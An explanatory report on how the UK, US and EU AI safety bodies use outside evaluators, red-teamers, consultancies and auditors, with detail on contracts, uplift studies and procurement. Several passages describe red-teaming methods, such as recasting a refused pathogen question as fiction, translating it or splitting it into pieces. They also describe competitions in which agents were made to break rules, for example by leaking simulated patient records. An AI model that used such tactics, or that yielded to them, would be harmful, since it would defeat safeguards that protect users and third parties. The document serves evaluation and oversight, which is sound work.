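# Government-funded AI safety research networks: how public bodies work with nonprofits, auditors and research organisations

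## How governments came to rely on outside AI safety experts

A government-funded AI safety research network consists of a public body, or public institute, that tests advanced AI systems or funds research on their safety, and the outside organisations that help it assess how dangerous those systems are. These partners are nonprofits, universities, security consultancies and small specialist companies, only some of which are paid. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models and control access to them, which is what the institute and its partners need most. The first such network formed in the United Kingdom in 2023.

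### One researcher in a ministry of 1,500

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce to research AI safety and advise on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where only one of roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

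That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to join, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September. Hogarth later wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* that Rajkumar was AI policy adviser to the Secretary of State. So it seems that nobody in the department had the job of testing models.

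The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a model that becomes better at writing software could add to cyber threats, and one that becomes better at modelling biology could add to biological ones. Somebody has to measure these abilities, and developers can do it, but they also have products to sell. The Taskforce therefore wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

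This is a good argument against leaving the judgement to developers alone, but it does not by itself show that a government should do the testing, because a university or a private laboratory is also a third party. Government did have two advantages over them in 2023. It could bring in people with access to secret intelligence about the threats, and the Taskforce's advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It could also get access to the developers' models. The Prime Minister had announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the Taskforce deep access, although no law required them to.

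Hogarth hired quickly. Eleven weeks after he began, he counted more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience on the research team, compared with Rajkumar's three. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the total at 150 years by 30 October. Combined years of experience are a crude measure of a team, and the Taskforce did the counting itself, but the figures do show how little experience the team started with. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Meanwhile, the government had invited other countries to a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November. The summit was eight weeks away when the Taskforce published its first report, and the Taskforce turned to outside organisations for work it could not yet do alone.

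### The first partners

ARC Evals, a nonprofit renamed METR later in 2023, had the task closest to actual testing. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. The Taskforce wanted it to assess, in time for the summit, the risks of models somewhat more capable than any yet built. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and RAND, the American policy research institute, were to help with the same work.

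Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity research and consulting firm, worked on risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI overlap. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software, led that work. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI.

Two other nonprofits had less technical tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways of governing technology, seconded its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the Taskforce. They were to develop social evaluations, which are roughly tests of how a model affects people and institutions. The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, was to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community before the summit.

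The number of partners depends on how they are counted. AISI's *First Progress Report*, a short web summary of the full document, gives four research partnerships. The full document has separate entries for four organisations. It mentions Redwood Research and RAND only in the entry for ARC Evals, where the Taskforce promised no more than to "be engaging" with them.

In October the government added three companies: Advai, a British firm that tests how AI systems hold up under attack; Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy; and Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported this on 20 October. The government's announcement, reproduced in SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), described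 the arrangements as contracts covering how far AI can improve what people can do in specialised fields and the risks around existing safeguards.

Ten days later Hogarth said the network had 11 organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It had grown from six in September, with three more added by 20 October and another two by the end of the month. Computer Weekly named the last two as Apollo Research, which was to help the Taskforce understand how people might lose control over AI systems, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for AI governance.

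Several of these outsiders had close ties to the developers. ARC Evals had worked with two of them, and Khlaaf and Paul Christiano had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had also co-founded the organisation behind ARC Evals. Such ties were hard to avoid because few people in 2023 had ever tested a frontier model, and those who had usually learned how by working with a developer. The Frontier AI Taskforce therefore only partly met the objection that companies were marking their own homework. The evaluators no longer answered to the developers for their findings, but some had worked for them and might hope to do so again. The Taskforce stated that its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but it gave no similar assurance about its partner organisations.

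### Three public bodies with different powers

The Taskforce was legally an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government. DSIT's most senior official answered for its spending, and DSIT's ministers answered for it to Parliament. This stayed the same when the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. AISI is a directorate of DSIT and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot stop a release or make a developer hand over a model.

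The American counterpart also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick presented the change as a turn towards innovation.

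The centre's third name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in most of their documents, as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by 12 October, when a Reuters report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, used the new name. An official notice of 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also uses it. Agencies did not have to correct historical documents, so the centre's earlier assessments still bear the name CAISI.

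For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. The centre's description of its job has also barely changed. In June 2025 NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on "commercial AI systems". The current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Like AISI, CAISSI depends on developers' consent. It makes voluntary agreements with them and with outside evaluators, and it leads unclassified tests for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

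In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, under the EU AI Act of 2024. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate models or appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and impose fines. Outside experts working with the AI Office may therefore work on enforcement cases, which partners of AISI or CAISSI cannot do.

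| Public body | Where it sits | Legal position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DSIT, a UK ministry | No regulatory powers; tests models by agreement | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023), Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023), AI Safety Institute (November 2023), AI Security Institute (since February 2025) |
| CAISSI | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | No regulatory powers; makes voluntary agreements | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023), CAISI (June 2025), CAISSI (since autumn 2026) |
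| AI Office | European Commission | Regulator of general-purpose AI models | AI Office (since 2024) |

### What the experts do

Most of the work these bodies need from outsiders is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In a simple evaluation, the tester gives a model a hundred programming tasks and counts how many it completes. Other evaluations measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using the model. The tester might give two groups of volunteers the same biology problem, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare the results. The British contracts of October 2023 already covered uplift. The method is still debated, and three years later NIST was asking for public comment on a draft about how to do it well.

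Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse when somebody asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and can add a filter that scans conversations and cuts off harmful ones.

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester might ask it again as a scene in a novel, in another language, or in ten innocent-looking pieces. If any version gets an answer, the safeguard has a weakness. Red-teamers probing the safeguards need them on, but testers measuring a model's capabilities often need them switched off, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Usually only the developer can provide a model with its safeguards off.

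Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model. AISI's *Third progress report* announced that the institute had begun this testing by early 2024, and NIST lists joint American and British pre-deployment tests among the centre's work. The timing matters because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. After release, a bad result is mainly a warning, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies.

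In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's systems or claims against a stated standard and reaches a formal conclusion. For example, if a developer has publicly promised to run certain tests before every release, an auditor would go through the records and state in writing whether the company had kept the promise. Auditors need a standard because they have to reach a verdict, whereas an evaluation can end with a score and leave the reader to decide whether it is acceptable. TechRadar reported that the AI companies that met President Trump in September 2026 signed voluntary commitments that include independent external audits.

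### Contract, grant, or agreement without payment

A public institute can obtain this work in three ways. The first is a paid contract, in which the institute specifies the work and pays a supplier to deliver it, as the Taskforce did with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. The institute can then set the deadline and keep the results confidential, which is useful when they list ways around a safeguard.

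A grant pays researchers for a project they have proposed themselves. The US National Science Foundation awards such grants across the sciences. It funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators around the country, as it explains on the page NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The funder chooses among the proposals but does not order a particular product, and the researchers normally expect to publish.

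In an unpaid agreement, each side contributes staff, data, equipment or access, but the government gives the partner no money. Developers usually let AISI or CAISI test their models under agreements of this type. CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined is also unpaid, because American law lets a federal laboratory contribute people and facilities to such an agreement but doesn't let it pay the partner.

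In September 2023 the Taskforce used the word "partnerships" for arrangements ranging from a secondment to a collaboration with a security firm. It did not state whether its arrangements with any of the six organisations would involve payment. Its list also does not show which organisations had to deliver a finished piece of work to the Taskforce, or which were free to publish their findings.

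## Who does which part of the work

This section groups the Taskforce's partners into five roles, according to what each partner delivers and who can send the work back if it is not good enough.

| Role | What it delivers | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves, with something to compare it with | Whoever commissioned the test, which may be a public institute or a developer |
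| Red-teamer | Working examples of a model failing or breaking its rules | The client or organiser that set the rules of the exercise |
| Research nonprofit | Methods and findings, usually published | Its board and donors, and a client only for the work that client pays for |
| Consultancy | Work to a client's specification, such as test questions, surveys or administration | The client |
| Auditor | A formal conclusion on whether a developer met a stated standard | The people who rely on the conclusion, even if the developer pays the fee |

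One organisation can hold two roles, because "research nonprofit" describes how an organisation is set up, while the other names describe a task. For example, a nonprofit that measures what a model can do is also an evaluator.

### Evaluators

In August 2024 DSIT hired Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, to investigate how far AI models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. The ministry's contract notice, *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), specified a randomised controlled trial. Groups with different levels of biology experience would carry out a laboratory task with help, assigned at random, from Google searches, a leading large language model (LLM, the type of model behind chatbots) or a human expert.

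The trial needs these comparisons to measure how much the LLM helps. If half of the people with the LLM finished the task, that would be alarming if only one in twenty finished with Google, and much less interesting if half did. The group advised by a human expert marks the upper end of the scale, because it shows how far good advice can take a beginner.

Imperial had to develop the trial "in close iteration with AISI" and then run it. So AISI chose the question and helped design the trial, while Imperial provided the laboratory and did the daily work.

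AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Imperial trial may be one of these studies. AISI gave no success rates with this finding but hoped to release more of its laboratory results later.

It was more exact about whether non-experts could write a workable protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. People using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of doing so compared with people who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 people in 100 succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 20 to 80, and 4.7 times those odds would mean about 54 successes in 100.

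AISI has described uplift experiments as slow and expensive, and they can take weeks, but it has planned many more. In September 2025, DSIT (2025) announced a contract for participants and a platform for about 20 uplift studies, plus 20 to 40 studies of how AI models affect their users. A year earlier, DSIT had paid a supplier to develop and run a whole trial. The new contract covers only participants and a platform, which suggests that AISI's own researchers now do more of the design.

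### Red-teamers

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack AI models for prize money. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the one it held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks using tools such as databases or payment systems. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The tools and records were simulated.

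*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest that tested whether determined people could make AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight developers, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

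About one attempt in 29 worked, but an attacker can keep trying, and a single success may be enough to leak a medical record. This rate is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary life, because the participants got immediate feedback and shared a prize pool of $171,800. A competition like this is useful for showing that weaknesses exist and which models have more of them. More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to these attacks.

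Gray Swan provided the platform and recruited the participants, who supplied the attacks. The developers supplied models, several of them unreleased. The public institutes coordinated the judging. Automated systems made the first decision, and Zou and colleagues explain that AISI had human experts available for appeals. On 2 April, four days before the contest ended, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute had become a co-judge.

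Afterwards the researchers made 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. They used it to test 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Red teaming commonly provides material for evaluations in this way, which is one reason the same firms often offer both.

A later Gray Swan competition drew over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and again at least one attempt succeeded against each model. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the American centre, said that it contributed to the method of analysis and would receive data from the contest, including the attack strategies, for use in its own security tests.

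Gray Swan is hard to place in the table above because it works for both governments and developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists AISI, CAISSI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as partners in a recurring Gray Swan competition. Reflection was co-sponsoring a Gray Swan contest with other developers while entering its own model as a target. Gray Swan is clearly a red-teamer, since it delivers a set of working attacks in each case. Its clients agree on most things, because developers want to find the weaknesses in their models as much as governments do. They are more likely to disagree about telling the public which model did worst. Zou and colleagues published success rates for the different models in 2025, so sponsorship by developers did not prevent an unflattering comparison in that case.

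### Research nonprofits

In January 2024 AISI needed tests of what models can do in biology when they have tools such as a search engine, which lets a model look up a DNA sequence it might get wrong from memory. DSIT hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI systems for biological research, for eight weeks from 5 February to 1 April (DSIT, 2024).

AISI later published results from tests of this kind in its trends report. Models with web search and biology software could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions did not name the sequences, but they struggled to put them together in the right order. FutureHouse may have built an early version of these tests, but the only evidence is the similar subject.

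Under such a contract, a nonprofit behaves much like any other supplier, but nonprofits differ in that they also publish work without a client. METR, formerly ARC Evals, developed a way to express a model's ability as a length of time. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AISI adopted the method for its cybersecurity tests and found that this length had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. Any other institute could also use the method, because METR published it rather than developing it under a confidential contract.

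### Consultancies

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, has helped AISI build chemistry and biology tests under two contracts. The first, announced in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), was for a set of automated benchmarks covering the full range of relevant abilities. The second followed in February 2025. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) lists the expected deliverables: questions or tasks, grading rubrics, and answers and grading from human experts. AISI would give detailed guidance on each.

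A specialist writes an open-ended question, and a rubric lists what a good answer must contain. People with doctorates answer the question to provide a baseline. Then the model being tested answers it, and a second AI model grades the answer against the rubric. Because the automatic grader can make mistakes, human experts also grade some answers, and the testers compare the two sets of marks. AISI listed help with this calibration as a deliverable in the tender for the second contract.

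By the end of 2025 AISI had two sets of more than 280 questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models had outscored the biology experts in 2024 and were now up to 60% above the expert baseline, or about 61% in biology. Deloitte probably wrote some of these questions, since it was paid for the same components, but AISI presented the results as those of its internal evaluations. This is normal for consultancy work, where the client decides what to ask, accepts or rejects the parts, and presents the conclusions as its own.

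Other firms have done work less directly involved in testing. Faculty was hired in November 2024 to support AISI's risk assessments of how attackers might get around a model's defences, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). Smarter Society, a small British company, administered a fund for buying evaluations made outside the institute, which did not require it to write any itself.

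### The auditor's missing standard

None of the contracts above was for an audit. Deloitte audits company accounts, but here it wrote questions and did not judge any developer.

AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the ability doesn't appear, the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. AISI was working on thresholds, meaning test results that it would define in advance as too dangerous without further safeguards. An auditor could then check whether a model had reached one.

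Suppose METR finds that a model can complete tasks that take an expert four hours. This is an evaluation. But if the developer had promised to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that could complete tasks that take an expert more than three hours, METR could also check whether the safeguard was in place, and its work would become an audit. The organisation and most of the technical work would be the same.

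American legislators have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would give auditors a larger role. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The sponsors had not introduced the bill when Transformer wrote about it in summer 2026.

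### The case for buying the work in

The usual argument against a public institute doing all of this with its own staff starts with the shortage of skills. Testing a model for biological risk takes a biologist and a laboratory, and testing it for cyber risk takes a security researcher. Both specialists have to work with someone who knows how to get the best performance out of a model. Few people can do more than one of these jobs, and an institute may need a virologist for only six weeks a year.

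Governments already employ many scientists. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research, ran an uplift study with its own biologists and used its own employees as volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten people with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with an AI model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. The laboratory did not need to hire a consultancy to find biologists or a bench to work at, but the researchers stated that ten participants were too few for a statistically significant result.

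Institutes also contract work out because public salaries are usually well below what AI companies offer, which may leave them unable to hire the people they want. A contractor can pay market rates, but it recovers them from the government through its fee, usually with something added for overheads. Contracting out therefore avoids the limits on public salaries but may not save money. Some experts do accept lower pay for work they think important. Hogarth's early recruits included people from DeepMind, and Transformer describes the American centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, although the centre is small.

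The need for speed can favour either permanent staff or outside contractors. Tests before a release have to fit into the time the developer allows. AISI's early plan had three levels: automated tests with a report in one to two weeks, another one to two weeks of more manual testing if the first results were worrying, and several weeks for full red teaming or an uplift study. Permanent staff can start the same day, but these periods are too short for a public tender. Contracting out is quick only if the contract already exists or the ministry skips competition, as it did with FutureHouse, which started work three weeks after the award.

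The best reason for buying in work is that demand rises and falls. Developers choose when to release models, so three may arrive in the same month. An institute with enough staff for that month would have too many for the rest of the year. Some tasks also need many people for a short time, such as 2,000 attackers or several hundred untrained volunteers, and no public body would employ that many permanently. AISI set up its fund for a similar reason. In a contract notice, AISI (2025) explained that it needed outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its collection.

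AISI's *Early lessons* also makes an argument unrelated to cost, that evaluation improves when several groups approach the same problem from different angles. A single team tends to keep missing the same things, even when the government funds it well.

### What the buyer has to be able to judge

Somebody on the government's side must still be able to tell good work from bad. In uplift studies, for example, competent researchers have reached results that seem to contradict each other.

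*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities, found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AISI's figure of 4.7 for the odds of writing a workable protocol is consistent with this. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks and found no significant difference on its main measure between those with and without LLMs. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The industry body Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic organisations funded this second study, which had no government funder.

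The first two studies tested answers and written plans, whereas Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the lab work themselves. Handling cells and equipment takes practice, which a good written plan does not replace. Somebody with the right training would notice this difference. An official without that training might conclude from the first two results alone that an LLM turns a beginner into a competent biologist, or from the third alone that there is no danger.

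The trial behind the third result could not detect a moderate difference, because hardly anybody finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make the LLM a hindrance, to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary of the risk, although it describes the main result correctly. The trial also tested only models from mid-2025.

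Someone who works for the government and understands the subject ultimately has to make the judgement. A ministry could ask a second contractor to review the first, but it would still need somebody to choose between their two opinions.

AISI's contracts mostly follow this logic. It bought questions, participants, laboratory time and administration, while its own staff guided the design and drew the conclusions. It also has a security reason to keep the early planning in-house. Deciding which abilities to test requires working out how somebody might cause harm, often using highly sensitive information about weapons and the people who might want them. Many contractors are not cleared to see such information, and a government would not want to share it widely among those who are.

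The number of experts a buyer needs depends on how much work there is. One good biologist can read a report on an uplift trial, but cannot guide two large contracts, attend to three new models and develop the next set of tests at the same time.

### AISI and CAISSI compared

The British institute, AISI, has far more people for this work than the American centre, although most of the leading developers are American. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems.

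Reports differ on how much larger AISI's budget is than that of its American counterpart, CAISI. In the summer of 2026, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

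These figures differ mainly because Transformer counted a loan. It put the American centre's funding that year at about $15 million, adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the regular $10 million. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both figures imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

If Transformer's two ratios are right, AISI also has up to twice as much money per employee. Some of that money probably goes to outside suppliers, so Britain seems to combine a large internal team with a lot of contracting. This would make sense if the buyer needs experts to manage what it buys. A very small institute needs more outside help but is less able to supervise it.

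The effect of the money is hard to judge. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. But the developers choose what goes into those documents, and the centre has other duties, such as testing foreign models. The institutes' own published assessments would allow a better comparison, but in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments.

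### Delegating the tests to Scale AI

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. This arrangement needed far fewer staff. Until then the institute had done its voluntary testing with large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the new arrangement was open to developers of any size.

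The institute and Scale AI's research laboratory would develop the tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and programming. Scale would then run them. A developer could have its model tested once by Scale and share the result with safety institutes in several countries. In its announcement, Scale argued that a government would otherwise have to build its own testing facilities, which would be costly and slow and would probably still not meet demand.

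The most important term in the agreement was that developers would decide whether to take a test and whether the American institute saw the result. The institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policy, so selective sharing could mislead it. If ten small developers had their models tested and the three whose models did badly kept their results private, the institute would not hear about the developers who most needed attention. It would see seven good reports and might think the whole field was doing better than it was.

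The institute shared in designing the tests, delegated running them and dealing with developers, and left developers in control of the results. This arrangement may be reasonable for mathematics and programming, since a poor score in mathematics endangers nobody and small developers could get a respectable test they might not otherwise have. It would be much harder to defend for tests of help with biological weapons, where the government most needs to see the bad results.

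Scale is also the clearest example of a firm that writes tests with a government and sells services to the companies that take them. Its main business was providing training data for AI models, and it had a one-year contract with the Department of Defense to work out how to test the department's own language models. Under its agreement with the institute, Scale did the work of an evaluator. But it answered both to the institute for the quality of the tests and to each developer as a customer, and many of those customers might also buy its data. In June 2025 Meta, which is also a developer, bought a large stake in Scale.

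Scale promised further details within weeks and hoped to set up similar programmes with institutes in other countries. Its announcement set no target for the number of tests and did not require developers to take them, so the agreement could be in force without producing any results for the government. Scale continued its research on evaluation, including the 2026 study of novices and biology, but that study cannot be attributed to the agreement without evidence of a link. The institute became CAISI in the same month that Meta bought its stake in Scale, and it continued to test models itself.

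### Institutes built as hubs

Other governments have built on institutions they already had, rather than assembling a large new team or delegating the work to a private organisation. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. Later that year, South Korea opened its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, with a consortium of companies, universities and other research bodies as partners.

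France announced its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government office that studies digital platforms. At about the same time, India chose a "hub and spoke" model in which a small centre coordinates projects at universities and other research institutions.

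A hub deals with the skills shortage by using people who already have public or university jobs, so it can start cheaply and does not have to compete with AI companies for a whole new staff. But those people have other duties. When a developer offers a model for testing, AISI can assign its own researchers the same day, whereas a hub's coordinator may have to ask several institutions to release theirs. A hub also still needs someone at its centre who can compare a cybersecurity agency's report with a university laboratory's and decide what the government should believe.

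## Contracts: how governments buy evaluations and research

DSIT's purchasing staff buy outside work on AISI's behalf, and NIST's do the same for the American centre. Both governments publish notices of their purchases, which are short and sometimes carelessly written, but record who was hired for AI safety work, how much the work was worth and usually how the buyer chose the supplier.

### From a need to a paid task

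In autumn 2024 AISI wanted to know how attackers could get past the safeguards on leading AI models, so DSIT paid Faculty £298,630 for a survey of those safeguards. The purchase followed the usual steps.

The procurement began with a specification, which describes the work so that bidders can price it. DSIT (2024) wanted a partner to map the "attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of selected closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. An attack surface is all the points where an outsider can reach a system, such as a chat window or a file upload, and an attack vector is one way in. DSIT advertised a price between £298,000 and £900,000.

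Research is hard to specify because nobody knows in advance what it will find. So when DSIT hired Pattern Labs, an AI security company, to study safeguards in September 2024, it listed only what the company "may produce": reports on new attacks and defences, code for both, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The company was to agree the precise requirements with AISI's researchers at the start of the project, then meet an AISI researcher once a week (DSIT, 2024). Under such a loose specification, AISI has little basis for rejecting disappointing work, so it relies heavily on the researcher who attends those meetings.

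The buyer then chooses a route to market, which is the legal procedure for finding a supplier. For the survey, DSIT used an existing list of approved AI suppliers. Bids closed on 16 September 2024, and DSIT chose Faculty a month later.

The order form, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), is short because most of its terms come from standard documents covering matters such as insurance, key staff and correcting poor work. DSIT had to fill in little more than the price, the dates and the two main subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. Faculty could not add its own terms, but any promise in its bid that was better for AISI than the standard terms would apply.

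Faculty had from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 to produce the contracted work. DSIT published the award notice on 13 November, two days after the work began.

American agencies often start a step earlier, by asking who could do the work. In February 2026 CAISI needed a company to run open-weight models, meaning models whose developers have published the weights. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) asked firms to describe what they could offer. A supplier would have to make new models available within a few business days of their release and keep no data from CAISI's use of them. NIST did not pay for the replies or commit to buying anything, but it expected to award a contract by the end of June.

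### Direct awards

In a direct award, a public body gives a contract to one supplier without inviting others to compete. DSIT bought several of the institute's first outside projects this way. It signed a £487,325 contract with Faculty on 5 September 2023, about six weeks before the government publicly named the company as a partner. DSIT justified the award in *AI Safety Research Services* by saying that "competition is absent for technical reasons", a ground that the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 allowed. It said Faculty had "a unique capability" but did not describe it.

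DSIT gave the same explanation, changing only the supplier's name, when it hired Gryphon Scientific for *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) and Pattern Labs for *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). The fourth case was *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, DSIT's March 2024 contract with Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

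In 2023 very few people had tested a frontier model, so the explanation is believable for some of this work. It is less obvious that only Turing Innovations could supply red teaming, because Advai, another government contractor, already did similar work. DSIT may have had good reasons in each case, but the notices did not specify the special capability, so a rival firm could not have argued that it had the same one.

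The main advantage of a direct award is speed. DSIT chose Pattern Labs on 15 January 2024, and the contract started on 1 February. In autumn 2023, with a summit eight weeks away, a full competition might not have produced a supplier in time.

DSIT listed price as the only award criterion in all four notices, but it received one tender each time and so had no other price to compare it with. It could still refuse a quotation that looked unreasonable. The price can also rise after work begins. In April 2024 DSIT changed the end date of the Pattern Labs contract and raised its value by 50%, from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

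A direct award lets officials choose the supplier they want. This works well if they know the field, but they can miss a better firm they have never heard of.

DSIT has continued to make direct awards. In April 2025, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) announced one worth £720,000 to Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In October, DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,543 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. The notice for that award, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), again cited an absence of competition for technical reasons and gave no details.

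### Call-offs

A call-off is an order under a purchasing arrangement whose suppliers and terms the government has already approved. AISI places most of its call-offs through RM6200, a government list of AI suppliers. RM6200 is a dynamic purchasing system, so new firms can join while the list is in use. A buyer sends its specification to firms on the list, compares their bids and fills in an order form like Faculty's.

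The standard terms save time, but the length of the process varies a lot. DSIT took 12 days from the closing date to choose Smarter Society, the company that ran AISI's evaluation fund, according to DSIT (2025). It took two weeks to choose RAND Europe for a £348,959 project on the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, which DSIT (2026) announced in January, and a month to choose Faculty for its survey. Bids for the second Pattern Labs contract closed on 6 June 2024, and DSIT awarded it on 17 September, more than three months later. These figures exclude the time AISI spent writing the specifications and the firms spent writing their bids.

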